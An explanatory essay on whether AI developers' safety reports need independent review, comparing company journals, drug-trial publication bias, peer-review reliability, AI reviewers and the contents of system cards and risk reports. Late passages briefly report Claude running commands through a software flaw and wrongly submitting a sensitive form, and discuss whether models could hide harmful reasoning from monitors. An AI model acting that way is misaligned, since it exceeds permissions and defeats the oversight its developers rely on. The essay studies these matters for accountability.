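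The Council of Science Editors likewise considers it a conflict of interest for editors to decide on papers from their own department, and suggests passing such papers to another editor. Teixeira da Silva, Dobránszki and colleagues (2019) add in *Editors Should Declare Conflicts of Interest* that the *Croatian Medical Journal* often hands the whole review to an outside editor. A journal owned by an AI developer could do the same for every safety report.

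Constrinus and colleagues concede that specialised subjects may have too few editors to avoid every connection, but say such conflicts should be rare and journals should disclose them. They also describe a journal that neglected its own rules. One editor's name appeared on the author lists of 43 papers only after their review had begun, and the editor went on handling most of them. The journal later moved to retract all 43. The editor blamed the journal's manager for continuing to assign the papers.

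### What an outside board can do

The value of the imaginary journal's outside board depends largely on how much work the board does. *Quality in Diamond Open Access Publishing* (2025), a set of rules for diamond journals, requires board members from more than one institution and at least two reviewers for each paper. A developer could meet the first requirement by adding a single professor to a board of its own employees.

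Nazarovets and Nazarovets (2025), in *Prevention of Endogamy in the Editorial Boards of University Journals*, call it "editorial endogamy" when people from the host institution are over-represented on a journal's board. Endogeny, by contrast, concerns who writes the papers. They also discussed both problems in a December 2025 post on the DOAJ blog.

University journals often become endogamous without any plan to favour anyone. They have little money and may need people who can attend meetings in person. Universities also like to give editorial posts to their own staff, whose careers benefit. Endogamy doesn't always produce bad journals. Nazarovets and Nazarovets cite research on American economics journals in which boards dominated by a few famous institutions were associated with greater influence. They consider endogamy defensible only if a journal has strong policies, external review and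 regular rotation of board members.

Nazarovets and Nazarovets suggest that larger journals aim to have at least half of their board members come from outside, but they warn that outsiders may be there for show. A study of social science and humanities journals in Croatia found that foreign board members were not generally distinguished experts and did little for the journals' influence. Poland's national evaluation system rewarded journals for having foreign board members, and journals added people who took little real part. Nazarovets and Nazarovets therefore want outside members to have definite duties. For a developer's journal, those duties could include choosing reviewers and voting on each report.

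An academic board can also resign, as the entire board of the *Journal of Informetrics* did in 2019 over its publisher's policies. It then founded a rival, *Quantitative Science Studies*. The threat of resignation gives a board some power because authors can follow the editors to the new journal. This threat would be weaker at a developer's journal. The board could embarrass the company by resigning in public, but the authors would stay because they are employees, and the company could immediately go back to posting reports on its website.

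### The Bell System Technical Journal

A company can own a journal, fill it with its employees' work and still earn the respect of its field. The best-known example is the *Bell System Technical Journal*. Nokia, the present owner, says in a short history titled *Bell Labs Technical Journal* that AT&T's Information Department first published the journal in 1922. It was a quarterly for its first 30 years and covered the science and engineering that AT&T needed to improve its telephone system.

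Two Bell employees, Hartley and Claude Shannon, published articles in Nokia Bell Labs' *Bell Labs Technical Journal* that became foundations of modern communications. Hartley's *Transmission of Information* (1928), which is on the journal's list of seminal works, was an early attempt to measure information mathematically. Shannon's 1948 paper established information theory.

Readers can learn little about a journal's ordinary papers from its owner's list of the greatest ones, and they can't learn what the company held back. AT&T both employed the engineers and published the journal, so it could decide which results they released, and readers had no way to know about experiments that managers kept private. An AI company would have the same power over its staff's evaluations.

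Readers could still check the papers that did appear. A mathematician could look for mistakes in Shannon's proofs, and an engineer elsewhere could build a circuit from a published design and see whether it worked. AT&T also had a practical reason to want correct results, including on how much information a wire can carry, because its own engineers had to run a telephone network on them.

AT&T must have had some commercial interest in what it published. Good papers brought prestige, and a company might favour articles that made its equipment look superior. But for much of the journal's content, AT&T cared far more about getting a correct answer than about getting a particular one.

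### Merck's sponsored journal

In the early 2000s the drug company Merck paid the publisher Elsevier to produce the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*. EASE's *Drug company made journal* (2009) notes that readers might have mistaken it for a peer-reviewed medical journal. The journal consisted of reprinted articles that seemed to serve only as marketing, and did not disclose Merck's sponsorship.

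The arrangement came to light in 2009, during an Australian lawsuit over Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the company had withdrawn in 2004 because of heart risks. The Scientist's *Merck published fake journal* describes two issues dated 2003, in which nearly all the advertising was for Vioxx and Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. The journal had no website and was not in MEDLINE, the main index of medical research.

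*The Tale Of Merck’s Fake Medical Journal* reports an expert witness's count at the trial: of the 29 articles in the second issue, nine related to Vioxx and 12 to Fosamax. Those 21 articles made up 72% of the issue, and all reached a positive conclusion about the company's drug. The witness found it understandable that a drug company would collect favourable papers and give them to doctors, and called that general practice "straightforward marketing".

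The journal had an honorary editorial board, but some of the doctors listed on it said that they had never agreed to take part and had never received an article to review, according to ABC News' *Aussie Civil Suit Uncovers Fake Medical Journals*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Elsevier Published Fake Journals* (2009) reports that Elsevier admitted to publishing six such journals in Australia between 2000 and 2005. Drug companies had sponsored all six without proper disclosure.

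Merck's journal might not have stood out on either percentage in the table. Its articles came largely from other Elsevier journals, so their authors did not have to be Merck employees or members of the honorary board. Some of the articles may have been sound and properly peer reviewed when they first appeared. The deception lay in the selection, since a doctor who read only this journal would have seen the favourable studies and missed the others.

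An AI developer could produce the same effect with genuine outside research. It might collect ten independent studies that found its model safe, leave out three that found problems, and publish the collection under an impressive title. Every author would be an outsider and every paper might be honest, so a reader would have to know about the three omitted studies to detect the bias.

### A society with tobacco money

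The tobacco industry's involvement with a scientific journal was harder to see. In the late 1980s the industry helped set up a learned society, the International Society of the Built Environment. The society had a journal, *Indoor and Built Environment*, whose subjects included environmental tobacco smoke, the smoke non-smokers breathe from other people's cigarettes. Evidence that this smoke was harmful would strengthen the case for banning smoking in offices and restaurants.

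In *Environmental tobacco smoke research published in the journal Indoor and Built Environment*, Garne, Watson and colleagues (2005) used the tobacco industry's own documents to trace its connections with the society. All six members of the society's executive in 1992, and seven of the eight in 2002, had financial links to the industry through its lawyers. In both years, about two thirds of the journal's editorial board had a history of such links.

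Garne and colleagues then examined the journal's 66 papers related to environmental tobacco smoke. They judged the conclusions of 40 of them (61%) favourable to the industry. Of those 40, 36 had at least one author with a history of association with the industry.

These counts do not prove that anyone at a tobacco company approved or blocked a paper. Scientists who already doubted the harm of second-hand smoke may have preferred a journal whose board shared their views, and the industry may have hired them because of those doubts. Garne and colleagues conclude only that there is "serious concern" that the industry had too much influence, which seems justified given who ran the society.

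The case suggests that a developer might not solve its problem by giving its journal to a learned society. *Indoor and Built Environment* formally belonged to scientists, but its board members could receive a tobacco company's money without working for the company. A count of employees among the authors or editors would therefore have missed most of the connections. Readers would have needed to know about consulting fees, which had passed through lawyers.

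An AI developer's journal would therefore need its editors and reviewers to declare more than their current employment. Past jobs, consulting work, research grants and shares in the company could all matter. Free access to expensive models could matter too, if a reviewer's research depended on it.

### Why Bell's journal earned more trust

Of the three journals, Bell's probably had the highest share of papers written by its owner, and it is the only one that scientists still admire. So a high share is not enough to condemn a journal. It matters more whether readers could check the results and whether the owner benefited from a particular answer.

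Readers of Bell's journal could check much of what they read with calculations or bench experiments. A doctor who read about Vioxx in Merck's journal could not repeat a clinical trial, and although researchers could run new studies of second-hand smoke, these needed many people and often years of observation. The prospects of Merck's and the tobacco companies' products also depended on the conclusions, whereas AT&T's telephone service seldom depended on what a paper found.

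Bell also put its name in the title of its journal, so readers could discount anything that sounded like advertising, while Merck and the tobacco industry hid their roles. A journal with Anthropic's or OpenAI's name on the cover would at least disclose its owner. But disclosure does not let readers check the findings, and industry sponsorship can be associated with favourable conclusions even in drug trials that disclose who paid.

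Some AI research is a lot like Bell's. If a developer publishes a method that makes models cheaper to train, other engineers can try it and will soon notice if it doesn't work, so the developer may exaggerate the benefits but can't keep up a false claim for long. A company journal could publish that kind of work with fairly ordinary peer review and deserve a reasonable amount of trust.

An AI developer that reports its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon is in a position closer to Merck's. The developer wants that result, and it may have good reason to keep the test questions and the model's answers secret, which prevents most readers from checking the report. If the report is wrong, the error may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

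The result a developer wants also depends on the test. Developers will usually want a high score in programming, because ability sells the product, and a low score in building weapons. An editor should therefore look for different mistakes in each. A reviewer might ask whether the model saw the programming questions during training, and whether the company tried hard enough to get the model to succeed on the weapons test.

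Outsiders can check some safety results once a model is on sale, as SecureBio did with o3, but they can't check results from a model that only employees use or from a test that requires the company to switch off its safeguards. An editor could ask the developer to state what an outsider would need to repeat each result in a report. Ordinary reviewers could repeat the results that need only a released model and a public set of questions. If a result needed access to the company's own systems, the editor would have to find a reviewer whom the company was willing to let in.

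## What peer review caught and missed in company-sponsored drug trials

Drug companies, like AI developers, test the products they hope to sell. But they send many of their results to journals they do not own, where an outside editor chooses the reviewers. For some drugs, researchers can compare the published papers with a regulator's file on the same trials to find out what the reviewers missed.

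### Antidepressants at the FDA and in the journals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and describe beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It later reports the results of those planned analyses and gives the FDA the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves.

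For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for a journal article on each trial. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. In a positive trial, the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome, the measure the company had chosen in advance as its main test.

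Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. They did not publish 22 of the other 36, and 11 more appeared in articles that made the result seem positive. Only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

In 2022 Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

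| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's reviews | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Trials that reached a journal | 51 | 24 |
| Of those, apparently positive | 48 (94%) | 17 (71%) |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effect is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Each of the 12 older drugs beat the placebo when the researchers pooled its trials, so the journals were right that the drugs worked, but they exaggerated the effect by about a third.

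Companies openly reported 47% of the newer drugs' trials that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published account of every trial of the two newest drugs agreed with the FDA's. The gap in average effect is less certain for the newer drugs, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Vilazodone had the worst publication record of the four drugs. Its maker ran seven trials, and the FDA judged two positive and five negative. Journals published only the two positive ones. Even if both papers were accurate in every detail, a doctor who read them would have been badly misinformed about the drug.

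A journal published two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, as a single paper with a positive result. The paper combined the trials and changed the planned method of handling patients who had dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that without that change, the combined result would not have been significant. The unimpressive results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section.

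This does not prove that journals turned away unfavourable results, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. There is a little evidence for the first explanation. In a psychology experiment reported in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, statistically significant results did not earn a manuscript higher quality ratings, which suggests that significance matters more when researchers decide what to submit. But the manuscripts were invented, and editors choosing papers for a busy medical journal may judge them differently.

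### Company sponsorship in other trials

Antidepressants might be unusual, because their effects are modest and trials of them often fail. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covers drugs and medical devices in general. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding.

The review reports its findings as risk ratios. Each is the share of company-funded studies with a given result, divided by the share of independently funded studies with that result. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally common in both groups. For favourable results on whether a treatment works, the ratio was 1.27, so if 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured the treatment, about 64 of 100 company-funded studies would. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values given the data, ran from 1.17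 to 1.37.

Company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable conclusions (interval 1.19 to 1.51), although Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality. The conclusions of company-funded studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results (ratio 0.83). Reviewers could have noticed this problem from the manuscript alone, which contained both the results and the conclusions.

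Most of the other bias was harder to find. The company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups at random, concealing the assignments or keeping track of patients. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer using a standard checklist of methodological faults would have found little reason to trust them less.

TranspariMED (2017), which summarised the review, lists the framing of the research question and selective reporting among the ways a sponsor can influence results. For example, a company could compare its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Part of the difference in results may have a more innocent explanation, since companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in. Using standard checks, the review found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes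 between company-sponsored and independent trials, which is surprising after the antidepressant studies. Independent researchers may report selectively just as often, or the checks may miss it when nobody has the trial's original plan.

### Why the reviewers could not see the problem

Suppose a company runs two trials of a new antidepressant. In its plan for both, it names a depression score after eight weeks as the primary outcome. In the first trial, patients on the drug do clearly better. In the second, there is no difference after eight weeks, but patients on the drug sleep better in week four.

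The company could leave the second trial unpublished, and then no journal would review it. The reviewers of the first trial would see a sound paper and have no way of knowing that another trial existed.

The company could instead publish the second trial as a study of sleep. The reviewers would check the sleep statistics and find them correct. If the manuscript left out the eight-week score, they would not know that this score had been the trial's main outcome. An FDA statistician with the trial plan and the raw data would quickly see the switch.

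The 11 misleading papers in the 2008 study misled readers in much the same way. Nine omitted the result for the planned primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a result that looked better. Turner and colleagues found that few articles named a primary outcome at all, so a reviewer could have asked which measure the company had chosen and when.

Knowing who paid for a study does not solve this problem. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports a survey in which most reviewers said they read a paper more carefully if an author had financial ties to the drug's maker. But about two thirds said such ties would not change their recommendation if they found nothing wrong with the design or statistics. That is reasonable when a company scientist is honest, but it also means a paper with a well-hidden switch will probably pass.

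An AI developer could switch outcomes in the same way. It might plan to test whether beginners can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help. If the beginners do alarmingly well, the company could publish the model's mediocre score on a written biology test instead. Reviewers could examine every question on the written test without learning about the laboratory study. An outsider with confidential access, such as METR has had when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, would be more likely to find it.

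### Registering a trial before it starts

Trial registration is meant to give everybody some of the information the FDA has. Before a trial begins, the company enters it in a public registry and states what it will measure. Outsiders can then see if the results never appear, and reviewers can check whether a paper highlights a different outcome from the one registered.

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law then made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

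Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the better reporting of newer antidepressants. They cite other studies with similar findings, including one that found less publication bias among trials of heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved after the 2007 law. But all of these studies compare one period with another, and antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials, so they might have changed their habits anyway.

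Compliance is poor. By the time of the 2022 study, companies and other sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in uncollected fines under the 2007 law. Many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials that were registered late or not at all. A registry is also of little use if reviewers don't check it, so an editor would need to assign someone to compare each paper with its entry.

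A registered report goes further, because peer review takes place before the study. Reviewers criticise the researchers' question and methods, and the journal provisionally decides whether to publish. If it accepts, the editor cannot later reject the paper for dull results, so the researchers have less to gain from finding a more exciting outcome. Reviewers can also fix a bad design before the money is spent, whereas at an ordinary journal they often see it afterwards.

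By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered registered reports, though the major medical journals had been slow to take them up. That shows the format is popular with editors, but not that it removes bias from drug research. In principle the format should deal well with switched outcomes, but it would do less about a trial that a company never proposed to a journal.

An AI developer could submit an evaluation in this way. Before testing a new model, it would send the editor the test questions, the number of attempts the model would get, and the score it would consider dangerous. For o3, a reviewer could have asked for the harder virology test before anyone knew the score.

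### Errors that reviewers miss in the text itself

Reviewers often overlook a mistake even when it is in the manuscript. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) recruited 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to each reviewer over the course of the study.

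On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that can put the healthier patients in one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

Using several reviewers helps. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, together they would find about six of the nine. In practice they would probably find fewer, since reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

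Other experiments have had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes one from 1998 in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts another, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions. The second result is worrying for safety reports, because their readers may look only at the conclusion.

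Training reviewers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-taught package, and both had only small effects. A Cochrane review of ten studies found that training may slightly improve error detection, and that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference.

Reviewers may do better with a more structured task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* gave trained junior researchers an online tool based on a checklist for reporting trials, and they spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. A journal of safety evaluations could use a similar tool to make reviewers answer specific questions, such as whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards switched off. But it is easier to write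 a checklist for inadequate reporting than for a badly chosen test.

### How much the choice of reviewers matters

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence revisited that experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

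The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had picked at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The actual disagreement rate was about a third lower than that.

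The results look worse for accepted papers alone. In 2021, one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted, nearly the same share as in 2014. Many of these papers were borderline, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a paper is interesting enough for a conference. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

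Borderline decisions matter less for safety reports, because the public needs to read a developer's evaluation whether or not it is interesting. It matters more whether different reviewers notice the same serious problems, and the 2021 experiment gives two small pieces of evidence on that. The conference ultimately rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. Reviewers in one set of committees flagged 23 papers for possible ethical concerns and reviewers in the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

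A developer that could choose between panels would therefore have an advantage, even if every panel were honest. It could also get a lenient panel by luck. An editor can reduce both risks by choosing the reviewers and publishing their reports.

### AI reviewers

AI models can now write reviews that editors often prefer to those of human experts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews of 124 unpublished papers by well-paid academics. An OpenAI model acting as judge ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review, and the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that three former journal editors, who each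 judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, also preferred the AI's work in most cases.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers. One way to study that is to compare the preprint, the version that authors post before review, with the published article. These comparisons are hard to interpret, because authors also make changes that reviewers didn't ask for, and a paper that barely changed may have been good to begin with. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used preprints for a different purpose in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They gave AI models the preprints of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, so that the models assessed the same manuscripts as the human reviewers.

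Forty-five scientists then rated 2,960 criticisms for whether they were correct, important and supported by evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the combined measure, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about issues that no human had mentioned. The models could also open the researchers' code, which busy human reviewers often skip. This would be useful for safety evaluations, where a scoring mistake may be hard to find among thousands of lines of code or model output.

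It is less clear how reliably AI reviewers catch a particular error. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 published papers and gave them to four models. The best model detected 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. When the models reviewed the original papers, the share they rejected or sent back for major revision ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Some of those papers may have deserved it, but with a range that wide, the verdict can depend largely on the choice of model.

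Two AI conferences have tried AI-assisted peer review on a large scale. One of them, AAAI-26, gave all 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 each. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors and committee members for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors. But 49.4% of responding committee members thought the AI had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

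The organisers of ICLR 2025 ran a randomised trial in which an AI model commented on peer reviews. It asked reviewers to clarify vague complaints or pointed them to passages they seemed to have missed. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) found that 27% of reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised reviews. The reviews became clearer, but acceptance rates were 32.3% with the feedback and 30.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

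AI reviewers may also repeat each other's mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that human reviewers who read the same AI assessment can miss the same problems, and suggests showing it to only one of them. A journal reviewing reports on Claude models would also be unwise to rely on Claude alone, since Anthropic would have built both the product and its reviewer.

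Stephen Turner (2026), who was not involved in the antidepressant studies, accepts in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI can help authors improve papers, but he wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish. That seems right for a developer's journal. A developer could run an AI review on its own report and quietly correct the embarrassing parts. This might improve the report, but readers would have no outside check on what the company left out.

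### What a reviewer would need for an AI evaluation

From the drug studies, we can be fairly specific about which problems an independent reviewer could find in a safety report. A good reviewer, human or AI, can find some of them by reading the text, but would need material that journals don't usually receive to find others.

| Problem in a safety report | What a reviewer would need to find it |
|---|---|
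| The conclusion goes beyond the results | The report |
| The developer chose an unsuitable test and described it openly | The report, and knowledge of the test |
| Some of the answers were scored wrongly | The model's answers and the scoring method |
| The developer changed the main measure after seeing the results | A plan with a reliable date |
| The developer left out a test that went badly | A complete list of tests, or access to internal records |

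Even the first two rows are worth having. Readers act on conclusions, so it would be useful if an editor could make a company delete an unsupported claim of safety. But the experiments with planted errors suggest that editors would still miss some problems in those two rows. Sending reviewers more data will not help much if nobody has the time or skill to examine it, so a journal might need to pay somebody to repeat the main analysis.

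AI evaluations are also harder for outsiders to review than drug trials. Antidepressant trials measure similar outcomes, and international guidelines describe how to run them. AI developers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even an honest plan could name a test that is too easy or a danger threshold that is too high, and registering the plan would only help show whether the developer followed it.

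Another difficulty is that AI developers run so many tests that registering every quick experiment would be impractical. A company might run a few dozen trials of a drug over several years, but AI developers can test a model many times in a day while still training it. A developer could instead register the evaluations that will decide whether it releases the model, and disclose how many earlier versions of each test it had tried. It should still report any unexpected danger it finds.

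AI evaluations are in one respect easier to check than drug trials, because an outsider with the model, the questions and enough computing power could repeat many of them within days. A reviewer with that access might not need to trust the developer's data, at least for the tests the developer had disclosed.

The antidepressant studies are also mainly about whether drugs work, while a safety report is about harm. There is less evidence on how companies report harm. Only four papers in the Cochrane review of sponsorship contributed to its comparison of harms, and the result was too uncertain to show whether sponsors' studies differed from others. Turner and colleagues do report that, in their earlier work on the older antidepressants, journal articles often described serious side effects incompletely and in ways that didn't match the FDA's information.

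The largest difference is the FDA's legal power. A drug company must give the agency its plans and raw data before it can sell a drug. Journals and their reviewers never had that power, and Turner and colleagues could measure what the journals had missed only because the FDA had kept its own record. An AI developer could imitate part of this by giving an outside body its test plans before each release and all the results afterwards. But if the developer left a test off the list, the outside body would not find out unless somebody had the right to inspect the developer's systems.

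## What AI developers' own reports contain and leave out

No regulator has as complete a file on an AI model as the FDA has on a drug, so the public depends mostly on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic publishes more than most. Besides system cards and risk reports, it now posts separate accounts of specific problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website. No outside editor can ask for changes before Anthropic posts these accounts.

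### What system cards include and omit

The system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, covers a wide range of tests. The tests on chemical and biological weapons alone included virology troubleshooting, short computational biology tasks and 33 private questions about biological weapons.

Reed and colleagues, who pointed out the problem with o3's virology score, examined three such reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the safeguards in place during the test, the uncertainty of the score, and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

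For most tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before finalising the ratings. They also published their reasons.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, but reports usually met far fewer for any single test.

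| Report | Criteria at least partly met | A detail it included | A detail it omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How OpenAI had changed a test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions | Confidence intervals for the virology score |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 | The score on each test that Anthropic would find worrying | An example from the private bioweapons questions |
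| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 | Confidence intervals for the virology score | Human experts' scores |

In its Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with a specialist. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. A reviewer who knew the tests could have asked Google to include the experts' scores, which were already public.

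None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how the company had prompted the model, or a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Without the prompting details, a reassuring score is hard to interpret, since a model may do badly only because nobody gave it suitable tools or enough attempts. Companies may have withheld some of this information to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies blank out sensitive words in an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, and let an independent party see the full prompting details and vouch for them.

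The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the ratings measure how well the companies described their tests, not whether the tests were good. Reed and colleagues also thought that reports were becoming more detailed, so developers may have filled some of the gaps since.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, to learn what it is capable of, or with them in place, to learn what an ordinary user could get from it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should report both. At the time, OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on.

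Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated what four models knew by asking chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone trying to make a chemical weapon might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally risky.

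Those models are now far out of date, and Bowen and colleagues describe their own danger thresholds as arbitrary. But the argument for reporting results both with and without safeguards doesn't depend on the numbers. Safeguards sometimes fail, and when they do, the result without them is the best guide to what the model might do. Anthropic's safeguards failed for some of its traffic in 2025 and 2026.

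### Outside testers in developers' reports

Some developers also let outsiders run part of the testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared these arrangements at eight developers for the late 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and the arrangements at the other five varied considerably.

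| Developer | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | Testers may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work |
| OpenAI | Nine, including METR and SecureBio | Two to three weeks | The company must approve findings from before release, but testers may freely publish later tests of the released model |
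| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Testers may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work |
| Z.ai | A research academy under a Chinese government ministry | Not stated | Testers may publish freely after release |

Much of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey, but it suggests that "external testing" in a system card can mean very different things. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods, but employees then judged how serious the results were and wrote them up. OpenAI had the final say on which findings went into its system cards, and its outside testers finished after employees were already using the model widely.

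Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and must give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company is exempt if it has shown that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) is 186 pages and describes the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July. Its main sections cover misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated all these risks "low", though with substantial uncertainty about new kinds of biological weapon.

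Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no separate section or rating for cyberattacks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary from a cybersecurity point of view, calls this odd because incidents in cybersecurity tests were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating. The company's automated monitors checked only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which those incidents occurred, a figure readers know only because Anthropic published it.

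The misalignment section is a long argument built from eight numbered claims. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies the first as the most important, that Anthropic's models probably can't hide harmful reasoning or actions from the people and systems that watch them. Several later claims rely on staff not having seen serious scheming, which is reassuring only if they would have noticed it.

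Outsiders can criticise an argument of this kind using the public text alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the claims one by one, finds several weakly supported, and leans towards calling the risk "medium". A medical journal would expect the authors to answer such criticism, but Anthropic is free to ignore it.

Anthropic's policy also required other staff to look for gaps and weak methods in the experts' draft report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it. They then had to share the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on adding little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

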